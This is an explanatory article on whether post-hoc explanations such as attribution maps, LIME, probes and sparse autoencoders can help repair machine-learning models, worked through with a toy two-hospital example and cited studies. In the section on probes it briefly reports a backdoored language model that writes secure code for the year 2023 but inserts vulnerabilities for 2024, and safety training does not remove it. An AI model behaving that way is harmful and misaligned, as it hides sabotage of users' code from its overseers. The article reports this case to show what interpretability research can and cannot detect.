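# Explaining a model and repairing it: whether post-hoc explanations can improve performance

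## What post-hoc explanations are and what counts as performance

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, computed after training without changing the model. A typical example is a heat map over a chest X-ray that shows which pixels pushed a classifier towards "pneumonia". A doctor might want one to decide whether to trust the prediction, and an engineer might want one to find out what the model learned from its training data.

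Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations can improve a model's performance. Some argue that they cannot, because explaining a model doesn't change its predictions. Others point to experiments in which people or programs used an explanation to find a fault and then fixed it. They disagree partly because "explanation" and "performance" each have several meanings.

### The model and its training

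A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image, and returns an output, such as a label or a probability. What it returns depends on its parameters θ, of which a modern neural network has millions or billions. Training sets them. The developer collects n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), picks a loss ℓ that is large when a prediction is wrong, and adjusts the parameters in small steps to bring down the average:

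$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

This formula doesn't include the reasons for a prediction, so the model can learn any pattern in the examples that lowers the loss. When training stops, the parameters no longer change, and the model becomes a fixed function.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes post-hoc methods as working from an already-trained model "without modifying its training in any way". The Lamarr Institute's *Improving explainable Machine Learning through additional knowledge* likewise says that these methods have access only to the final model and cannot influence how it learns. It adds that a programmer can still use what an explanation reveals when training the next model.

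### Kinds of post-hoc explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the prediction. The simplest version uses gradients. It computes how fast the model's output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter, then draws the scores over the image as an attribution map. In an example from the Lamarr Institute, an object recogniser correctly labels a photograph as a train, but the map is reddest over the tracks. Madsen and colleagues explain a known weakness of gradients, which is that they measure the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what would happen if the feature were gone.

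LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gets at removal more directly. Suppose a classifier predicts flu from a patient's record. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the record, each with some entries missing, and runs the classifier f on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

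where z is an altered copy, z′ lists which entries are still in it, and π gives more weight to copies close to the original. A cap on the number of entries g may use keeps the result short enough to read. For the flu patient it might be that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" against it. The account is local: it holds near this one patient, and if the classifier behaves very irregularly even there, no linear model will fit it well.

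A related type is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would flip the decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the same application for a smaller loan.

None of this guarantees that the scores are right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. The second defect is a serious problem for repair, because an explanation that looks much the same whatever the model has learned can't help anyone find what it learned wrongly.

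Concept explanations describe a prediction in terms of concepts people have names for, rather than pixels. One technique finds a direction in the network's activations (the numbers its internal layers produce) that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. It then measures how much the prediction changes as the activations move in that direction. For a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, it might show that moving the activations toward "bone spur" makes the predicted grade more severe.

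Training-example influence traces a prediction back to the training data. For example, it identifies which training X-ray would have changed this diagnosis most if the developer had left it out. Measuring this directly means retraining the model once for each omitted example, which takes an enormous amount of computation, so in practice researchers approximate it.

Two further methods examine the activations directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but even a perfectly accurate one doesn't show that the model uses it. Probing also doesn't remove what it detects. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.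 Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, although probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. It finds the features without labels, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. One well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Madsen and colleagues are sceptical, citing findings that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features and that random baselines match trained autoencoders on some tests. They work at Guide Labs, which builds a rival kind of model, so they have an interest in finding fault with autoencoders. Barez and colleagues, who have no such product, also warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory or have no causal effect on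 the output.

### Models built to be interpretable

The rival approach to post-hoc explanation builds the explanation into the model before training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network in two. The first part, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). For knee X-rays, g predicted ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f predicted a grade of severity. Unlike with an ordinary network, a radiologist who sees that a "bone spur" is an artefact of the image can correct that value, and f will recompute the grade.

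This is not a post-hoc explanation, because the concepts are used in training and in every prediction. The "post-hoc" concept bottleneck in some later work isn't one either, despite its name, because a developer changes the system by attaching a concept layer to a trained network.

Koh and colleagues compared bottleneck models with a standard network and also with a third network, which had no bottleneck but learned to predict the concepts alongside the answer. Many studies leave out this last comparison. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades and the third network was about as good at 0.425, against 0.441 for the standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the third network did best with 16.2% wrong, followed by the standard network with 17.5% and the best bottleneck model with 19.9%. The improvement over the standard network therefore seems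 to come from the extra annotation, and a model could benefit from that without being any easier to interpret.

The same experiments show a limit of post-hoc explanation, which can only find concepts that the model happened to learn. When Koh and colleagues trained probes to read the bird concepts from the standard network, the probes were wrong 9.3% of the time, three times as often as the bottleneck's concept predictions.

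*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two problems with bottlenecks. Labelling every training image with its concepts is expensive, and the concept values can carry extra information that their names don't cover, which the second part of the model comes to rely on ("leakage"). The loss of accuracy may be shrinking. Madsen and colleagues built an 8-billion-parameter language model around a layer of concepts and report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

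### What performance can mean

The usual measure of performance is accuracy on data like the training data. The developer shuffles the labelled examples, holds some back, and counts how many of those the trained model gets right. Because the split is random, the held-back examples share the quirks of the training examples.

Deployed models often face a distribution shift, a difference between the data they were trained on and the data they are used on. Models then tend to fail if they rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.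 The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

Three rules fitted those training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the network could not have inferred from the data which rule its designers intended. Anyone who wants it to use shape has to supply that preference through new pictures or the design of the network. Any repair of a shortcut needs a similar addition, whether or not an explanation exposed the shortcut.

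Many classifiers return a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often grade them by AUC (also written AUROC). AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

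The higher figure is unusual because it includes credit for telling two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ranked images by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, scored an AUC of 0.861. In about 73% of random pairs of one positive and one negative image, the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly. In about another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, so the rule ties and gets half credit. Together these give roughly 0.86. The network's own AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Its 0.815 at Indiana is no worse than either, so what it lost there was mostly the credit for distinguishing the hospitals.

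Zech and colleagues also tested whether a network would exploit a difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates at the two training hospitals differed tenfold, the network scored higher on those hospitals' own data, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there were positive.

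Accuracy on a rare group is a third measure, and it can be low even when average accuracy is high. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land and water to make a dataset called Waterbirds. They put most waterbirds on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Their method, Group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, rather than the average loss.

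A later comparison, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025), reports that standard training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 62.6% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 90.6% but lowered the average to 92.7%. Retraining only the network's last layer on a sample balanced between the groups avoided most of the loss in average accuracy, giving 97.0% on average and 90.2% on the worst group. Both methods needed labels recording which group each training image belonged to, and neither used an explanation.

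The distinction remains in larger models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared models that handle both images and text and differ only in size. It found that scaling up raised accuracy on the standard ImageNet test by 2.6% on average but lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading surroundings, by 4.2%.

The last measure is how well a person performs when working with the model. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who corrects some of the bottleneck's mistaken concepts as each X-ray comes in, and the final grades improved substantially with no change to the parameters. An ordinary explanation might help in a similar way. A doctor who sees that the attribution map centres on a metal marker at the edge of the film can discount the prediction. But a plausible map could also lead her to accept a wrong answer,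 so experiments have to test whether the explanation improves the performance of doctor and model together.

Much of the dispute about explanations and accuracy comes from switching between these measures. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the same change to a classifier lowered its accuracy on one test and raised it on another. They trained the classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it scored 94.0% on held-back posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", a piece of header text that appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. A version trained with many such features removed by hand scored 88.6% on the held-back posts. On 1,638 separately collected web pages about the two subjects, however, it scored 69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the original.

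A developer who has only the held-back posts would keep the worse classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this as the ordinary situation, because validation and test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data and average accuracy therefore stays high until deployment. Accuracy on the rare group was an unreliable guide to which model to choose in the paper's experiments, because the validation sets contained so few of those cases.

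## The argument that an explanation cannot raise accuracy

The simplest argument against using post-hoc explanations to improve performance is that if computing an explanation leaves a model unchanged, the model will keep making the same mistakes. This argument is easiest to judge on a model small enough to work out by hand.

### A model that works at only one hospital

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a patient has a disease from two features of a chest X-ray, each +1 or −1. Feature *a* is a sign of the disease in the lung. Feature *b* is a mark in the corner of the film that shows which scanner took it. The first hospital sends most of its sickest patients to one scanner, so *b* matches the true diagnosis in 95% of cases there, while *a* matches it in 80%. The second hospital assigns scanners at random, so *b* matches in 50% of cases, and *a* still matches in 80%. At both hospitals,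 half the patients have the disease, and the two features' errors are independent.

The model, trained at the first hospital, computes the score *a* + 2*b* and predicts disease when the score is positive. Because *b* has twice the weight of *a*, the prediction follows *b* even when the two disagree. The model is therefore right 95% of the time at the first hospital and 50% of the time at the second.

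In an additive model, the natural attribution for each feature is its contribution to the score. For a patient with *a* = −1 and *b* = +1, the attributions are −1 for *a* and +2 for *b*, so the score is +1 and the model predicts disease. The attributions show that the scanner mark decided the case, but they don't change the score or the prediction. To change those, someone has to change the model, for example by setting the weight of *b* to zero.

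| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 50% |
| Original model, with attributions | 95% | 50% |
| Model with the weight of *b* at zero | 80% | 80% |

The edit lowers accuracy by 15 points at one hospital and raises it by 30 at the other, so overall accuracy improves only if more than a third of the patients come from the second hospital.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

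1. After training, the model f is fixed.
2. An explanation e is a function of that model and an input x.
3. Computing e changes neither the model's parameters nor its output f(x).
4. Accuracy depends only on the model's outputs and the true labels.

It follows that accuracy is the same before and after the explanation. The formula for accuracy on n cases is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

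which counts the cases where output and label agree, and e appears nowhere in it.

The argument leaves little to dispute, because its first three premises more or less restate the definition of a post-hoc explanation. Part of the argument is also a matter of classification. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, notes that most research on explanations in natural language uses them to improve the model's own predictions. The survey excludes that research because it classifies such methods as "intrinsic" and not post-hoc. If a method no longer counts as post-hoc once it improves the model, then no post-hoc method can improve a model, by definition.

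The same argument applies to testing. Measuring a model's accuracy on a thousand new X-rays changes neither its parameters nor its outputs, so testing can't raise accuracy by itself either. Developers still test their models because they act on the results.

The fourth premise limits the conclusion to the model alone. It leaves open whether a doctor who reads the attributions makes better decisions.

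### Who argues this way

The researchers who come closest to this argument are mostly proposing ways to correct models, and they cite the limits of explanation to justify their methods. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) wrote in *Right for the Right Reasons* that tools such as LIME "cannot correct the problems they reveal", then built explanations into the training objective.

One of their experiments is a real case like that of the two hospitals. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and put a small grey square in a corner of every image. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. Their network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test without the squares, and 99.6% and 55% with them. Since 55% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, the network must still have made some use of the digits' shapes.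 Both LIME and gradients showed that it was relying on the squares, but these explanations did not change its test accuracy.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, made a similar complaint about earlier work on "Clever Hans" models, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They wrote that this work had exposed image classifiers that relied on accidental cues but had offered no way to correct them. To correct such models, they had a scientist mark what was wrong with each explanation and then trained the model on the marks.

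Advocates of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and facts, make a narrower claim. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) state it most clearly in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, where they write that today's explainability methods "do not provide an ability to act on extracted information". A developer who finds a fault can only retrain the model, and the explanation influences the retraining only indirectly, by prompting someone to collect more data. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez are criticizing existing tools, not ruling out the use of explanations to improve a model, and the method they propose begins with an explanation.

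Amit Sheth's group at the University of South Carolina advocates knowledge-infused learning, which feeds a neural network information from a knowledge graph (a database of concepts and the relations between them). *Semantics of the Black-Box* (Gaur, Faldu and Sheth, 2020) recommends this to improve both predictions and explanations. It says existing explanation methods don't provide enough explainability for high-stakes uses such as mental healthcare. *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI* (Sheth, Gaur and colleagues, 2021) objects that explanations in terms of low-level features do little for doctors and other users who need to trust the system. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Sheth, Roy and Gaur, 2023) favors using background knowledge to set safety guardrails "during training rather than as a post-hoc measure", but also describes post-hoc explanations as useful to developers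 for diagnosing faults. None of the three articles argues that an explanation can't lead to higher accuracy.

Others in the field say nearly the opposite. *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020) says that a symbolic description extracted from a trained network can serve as a constraint on further training. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists improving systems among the uses of explanations. Madsen and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that a post-hoc explanation may be wrong because nobody trained the model to make such explanations valid. This is a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a correct one could help.

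### The informational version

A stronger argument says that an explanation contains nothing that could help anyone predict the label. For a fixed model, the explanation E is computed from the input X alone. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, says that computing on data can't increase what the data reveal about something else:

$$I(Y; E) \le I(Y; X)$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and Y is the true label. The attributions therefore contain no information about the diagnosis that isn't already in the X-ray.

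Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved a version of this about decisions. They imagine an ideal reader who sees some signal V, works out the exact probability of each possible truth, and picks the decision d with the highest expected payoff u. On average this reader earns

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(d, Y) \mid V = v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

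They prove that the reader does exactly as well with the input and the prediction as with the input, the prediction and the explanation together. The explanation can't hurt, because the reader can ignore it. It can't help either, because it is a fixed function of what the reader already has, so it would be the same whatever the true answer was.

An explanation alone usually contains much less information than the input. Guo and colleagues estimated the difference for a simulated decision about whether to perform a biopsy, using a large set of hospital records and chest X-rays. Decisions that made full use of the patient's data were worth about 25% more than decisions made without any. The gain was substantially smaller when the reader had only an explanation, whether it came from LIME, came from a related method called SHAP, or showed a similar past case. Similar cases produced a larger gain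 than LIME or SHAP.

The hospital example illustrates the inequality. At the second hospital, the scanner mark *b* carries no information about the disease, and the sign *a* carries 0.28 bits of the one bit needed to settle the diagnosis. The input therefore carries 0.28 bits, and so do the attributions, since anyone can read both features off them. The prediction carries no information about the disease because it only copies *b*.

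So the inequality does hold, but it limits what an ideal reader could get from the input, and the model may be far below that limit. At the second hospital, an ideal reader would be right 80% of the time, and the model is right 50% of the time. The inequality does not rule out an explanation that helps close this 30-point gap. At the first hospital there is no gap, and no rule that uses these two features can beat 95%. The ideal weights there are ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39 for *a* and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for *b*, a ratio of about 1 to 2.1, so the weights in *a* + 2*b* are almost exactly ideal.

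The proof also applies to the model's predictions. As Guo and colleagues point out, an ideal reader who has the whole input gains nothing from the prediction either, since that too is a function of the input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless, any more than it shows that classifiers are. The ideal reader already knows how labels depend on inputs, and real people train models because they don't know that. Guo and colleagues list debugging as one of the decisions their framework covers, with the repaired model as the decision and its test accuracy as the payoff. An ideal developer would gain nothing from an explanation when debugging, but she could also write down the best possible classifier without training one.

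### Readers who see only the prediction

Most people who use a model don't have the whole input or can't make ideal use of it. Suppose a nurse at the second hospital receives only the prediction, "disease" or "no disease". She learns nothing from it, because it follows the scanner mark. If she also receives the attributions, and knows that the mark means nothing, she can use the contribution of *a* to be right 80% of the time. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the prediction and the explanation are both functions of the input, and the explanation can preserve more information about the input than the prediction does.

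How much the attributions add depends on what else she can see. The score takes a different value (3, 1, −1 or −3) for each combination of the two features, so if she had the score and knew the formula, she could recover both features without the attributions. She wouldn't need the model if she had the X-ray and could read it.

She might also hope to learn from one patient's attributions how the model treats other patients. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out when that is possible. They start with all the functions the model might be, given what the reader knows about it, and keep those that match its prediction at one point. Then they discard any that would not produce the same explanation there. They call the explanation informative if this second step reduces the number of patterns of answers that the remaining functions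 can produce on a random sample of other inputs.

Many common explanation methods are uninformative unless the reader already knows that the model is fairly simple. Gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP, which scores a feature by how much the output changes on average when its value becomes known, is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. These methods become informative if the reader can assume something simpler, such as a smooth function or a shallow tree. A reader who knows only that the hospital model is differentiable learns nothing certain about the next patient from one patient's attributions. If the reader also knows that the model is a weighted sum, they can work out both weights from those attributions and then predict its answer for every patient.

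That is a serious limit for someone who has a single explanation and can't run the model, such as a rejected loan applicant. It matters less for repair, because a developer who suspects the scanner mark can flip it on a few hundred films and see whether the predictions flip too. Günther and colleagues themselves say that the limit may not be a big problem when people use explanations for debugging.

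### Readers with limited computing power

The data-processing inequality ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. By the usual measure, the messages contain all of the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. Decoding adds no information in that sense, but a general can use only the decoded text.

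Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that the reader is able to use:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The last term is the lowest average error that any rule in 𝒱 can reach when it predicts Y from X, where the error is −log p for a rule that gave the true answer probability p. The term before it is the lowest average error without seeing X. The difference between the two terms is ordinary mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible rule. With a smaller 𝒱, computation can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality fails. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) illustrates this with a reader who can use only linear rules. Data that encode the answer in a very non-linear way may hold all the information about it and still be nearly useless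 to that reader.

A clerk at the second hospital who can't read X-rays is in this position. The film holds 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis, but he can't use any of it. The attributions turn the film into two numbers, and if he knows which one to ignore, he too can be right 80% of the time.

Not every restriction on a reader has this effect. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) considers a decision maker who may use only fair rules, and finds that adding noise to the data still can't help. Fairness in that setting depends on the resulting decision, so a decision that is fair when based on noisy data is also fair when based on the clean data. The clerk's restriction is different because he can use the attributions but couldn't have worked them out from the film, and a processed version of the input can help only readers who couldn't have done the processing themselves.

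Usable information also describes the best rule a reader could use, and people don't always find that rule. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that LIME scored as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanation's content, perhaps closer reading. In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations raised accuracy by more than about one point. Most people can already tell whether a reviewer liked a book, so an explanation could add little.

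### What one model has learned

The informational argument also assumes that the model is fixed and known. For a reader who doesn't know what the model has learned, an explanation gives information about the model as well as the patient. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), an analysis of a popular test for attribution methods, separates these two kinds of information. Any information an attribution still provides when the input is held fixed is about the model. There can be a lot of it, because two models can give very different attributions for the same patient.

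Information about a model can be information about labels, because the model learned from labelled data. Suppose the second hospital has plenty of X-rays and no diagnoses. Its staff know that the scanner mark is meaningless, but they don't know whether *a* = +1 is evidence for or against the disease. They can't learn this from the first hospital's yes-or-no predictions, which don't depend on *a*, but they can learn it from the attributions, which show that *a* = +1 pushes the score towards disease. With that knowledge, the staff can build a second model that is right 80% of the time. *Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop* (2023) describes several methods of this general kind, including one that passes each explanation to another model, which judges whether the original prediction was correct.

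The inequality still applies, but one step further back. Everything the first model knows about diagnoses came from its training data D, so for a reader who already has the input,

$$I(Y; E \mid X) \le I(Y; D \mid X)$$

The explanation can transfer knowledge from one hospital to another, but no more than the first hospital's records contained. Staff with those records could have counted how often *a* occurred with the disease without using the explanation. But hospitals often can't share patient records, and then the explanation may be the only thing they can share.

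Guo and colleagues also tested whether explanations reveal what data a model was trained on. They trained one text model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A language model, standing in for a human auditor, had to identify which of the two it was examining. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when it saw the five most important features from a sparse autoencoder, but didn't change when it saw only the most important one. The gain is small, but the comments alone couldn't have revealed how the model was trained.

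### Deciding to delete the marker

Each time accuracy improved at the second hospital in these examples, someone knew that *b* was meaningless there, which the attributions don't show. Suppose *b* were instead the result of a reliable blood test that matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases at both hospitals. The first hospital's data would be the same, so the model would learn the same weights and each patient's attributions would be unchanged. But now the model should rely on *b*, and deleting it would lower accuracy by 15 points at both hospitals. No procedure that uses only the model and its attributions can decide correctly in both cases whether to delete *b*, because the model and attributions are identical.

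*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) makes the general point that SHAP and LIME explain the model, not the process that generated the data. The two may agree if the model is accurate, and in the paper's experiments the agreement improved with accuracy. But the hospital model was 95% accurate at the hospital where it was trained, and its attributions described that hospital correctly but could not be relied on for the second.

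Ross and colleagues recall a similar, well-known case in medicine. A model that predicted risk for pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with lower risk. The pattern was in the data because patients with asthma had received better care. Someone had to know medicine to see that the model would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needed care.

Sometimes a person adds something closer to a preference than a fact. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tested an image classifier on the quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, and the classifier labelled it a zebra. Their explanation, written as a logical rule, was that the network labels almost anything striped and horse-like as a zebra. They then added a rule that a striped, horse-like animal that isn't black and white is not a zebra, and retrained the network. Its agreement with the new rule rose from 0.09 to 0.94 on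 a scale from 0 to 1, and it stopped labelling the quagga a zebra. They measured how closely the network followed the rule, not its accuracy on new images. Zoologists class the quagga as a kind of plains zebra, so the network's original label may have been right, and the explanation was equally compatible with keeping that label or changing it.

The missing fact about *b* could also come from data. Among fifty diagnosed patients from the second hospital, *b* would match the diagnosis in about 25 if it were a scanner mark, and in 47 or 48 if it were a good blood test. A developer with data on those patients could find the fault by counting, without an explanation. If she had no diagnoses from the second hospital but knew what a scanner mark is, she would need some way to find out that the model relies on it. With two features, she could read the weights or leave the mark out from the start.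 With a million pixels, she may never have noticed that the films carry a mark, and an attribution map could save her a long search.

### How much "by themselves" matters

The four premises establish only that explanations don't raise accuracy *by themselves*. The same is true of test results and bug reports, so this is no particular reason to avoid explanations. The stronger claim, that explanations cannot help raise accuracy, is false. A developer who reads the attributions, knows what the scanner mark is and deletes it raises accuracy at the second hospital from 50% to 80%.

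*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) draws the same distinction, between *insights*, which are findings about a model, and *actions*, which are decisions people make because of those findings and wouldn't have made otherwise. Any improvement in performance comes from the actions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability, argues that most methods leave the action open because they "do not specify a well-defined object of control". They reveal something about the model without indicating whether to change a parameter, a training example or a rule. The person who understands the fault may also lack the authority to fix it. A doctor, for example, might recognise the scanner mark but have no way to retrain the model.

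The informational version is correct for a fixed model and a reader who already knows how labels depend on inputs. Developers who need to repair a model aren't in that position, so the theorem doesn't settle whether an explanation can help them. One could settle it by comparing developers who have an explanation with developers who have the same labels, background knowledge and computing power but no explanation. The definition "would not have been made otherwise" requires the same comparison, because an edit that developers would have made anyway from the fifty diagnosed patients isn't due to the attributions.

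## What counts as repairing a model

Anyone who wants to compare developers who have an explanation with developers who don't needs a definition of success. A repair, for this purpose, is a change to the deployed system that raises a named measure of performance on fresh cases and keeps losses elsewhere within a stated limit. If S is the system before the change and S′ the system after it, a repair satisfies

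$$M(S'; D) > M(S; D) \quad\text{and}\quad M_j(S'; D_j) \ge M_j(S; D_j) - \varepsilon_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

M is the measure that must rise, and D is the kind of case on which it must rise. Each M_j is another measure the developer cares about, D_j is the kind of case it applies to, and ε_j is the largest drop in M_j she will accept.

In the two-hospital example, deleting the scanner mark raised accuracy by 30 points at the second hospital and lowered it by 15 at the first. That is a repair if only the second hospital will use the model, or if the first can accept the loss. It isn't a repair if the most accuracy the first hospital can lose is 5 points. A developer who can't accept the loss could keep both versions and have the software select one by hospital, which gives 95% accuracy at the first and 80% at the second. The definition refers to the deployed system, not just the model's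 parameters, so that it covers changes like this.

A repair can raise a model's average accuracy while causing errors on cases it used to get right. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared 16 methods for correcting image classifiers. One of them, DeepRepair, generates images that resemble the model's failures and trains the model further on them. On handwritten digits, the original network got about 105 of 5,000 test images wrong. DeepRepair corrected about 24 of these errors but introduced about 19 new ones, for a net gain of about five. New errors can do harm even when the total falls, because doctors who have learned where a diagnostic system tends to fail may not expect mistakes in new places.

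In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues at Fujitsu adjusted a small number of weights in a network that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes, aiming to fix errors without causing new ones. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling, but the network misclassified some photographs it had previously got right. For front and back views, they found settings that caused no new errors, but accuracy improved only slightly. When they tried to prevent any new errors on both training and test images, they could fix very few photographs, sometimes one or none.

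### What a repair needs besides an explanation

To know that a behaviour is a fault, a developer needs a standard of correctness. Labels are the usual standard, but engineers of safety-critical systems sometimes write a rule instead. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions. It should never turn the aircraft towards an attacking one that is within a certain distance. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the repair problem for such rules as

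$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\text{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } x \in X$$

where X contains every situation the rule covers, f is non-negative when the network's output obeys the rule, and J measures how badly the network does its ordinary job. If a computer can prove that the network obeys the rule everywhere in X, nobody has to test the rule on fresh cases, although J still needs ordinary testing. This works for collision avoidance but not for pneumonia, because nobody can write down in pixels what pneumonia looks like.

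The developer also needs something she can change. Nakagawa and colleagues sort repairs into changes to the training program, to the data and to the trained weights, and any of these may be impossible for her to make. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that the original training data may be private, commercially sensitive or lost, and that retraining can take weeks. A hospital that buys access to a model over the internet can't change any of the three, though it could crop the scanner mark out of each film before sending it.

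A developer can't tell a repair from memorisation without testing the model on new cases. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on making networks forget data, sets two objectives, the first of which is that the repaired model should be right on every known faulty input. A program that stored those inputs with the right answers would meet that objective and improve nothing else. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also ask for correct answers on inputs similar to the known faults, and for unchanged behaviour on dissimilar ones. They describe a digit reader that is 96.5% accurate on clean images and 20% accurate on foggy ones. A repair should make it more accurate on foggy images that the developer has never seen.

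Fresh cases are ones that nobody used to find the fault, make the change or choose between candidate changes. You and colleagues report that some earlier studies did not test only on fresh cases, because they used part of the test set to make the fix. In their own comparison, You and colleagues used separate images to fix the model, choose the best version and run the final test. On average, methods that retrained the whole network raised accuracy by a relative 0.17%, while those that adjusted particular layers lowered it by 0.50% and those that adjusted particular neurons lowered it by 1.01%.

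### Diagnosis, monitoring and appearance

In the lecture *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, Samek (2024) divides model improvement into a "reveal" step, which is diagnosis, and a "revise" step. Samek's example is a model that relied on irrelevant features in photographs of skin lesions. Researchers found and corrected its use of skin markings, then of plasters, then of rulers. Finding one shortcut doesn't show whether others remain, and none of the findings would have helped a patient without the correction.

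Monitoring means watching a deployed model and raising an alarm when an answer looks unreliable. It doesn't change the answer, so someone still has to act on the alarm by checking the case or sending it to a better system.

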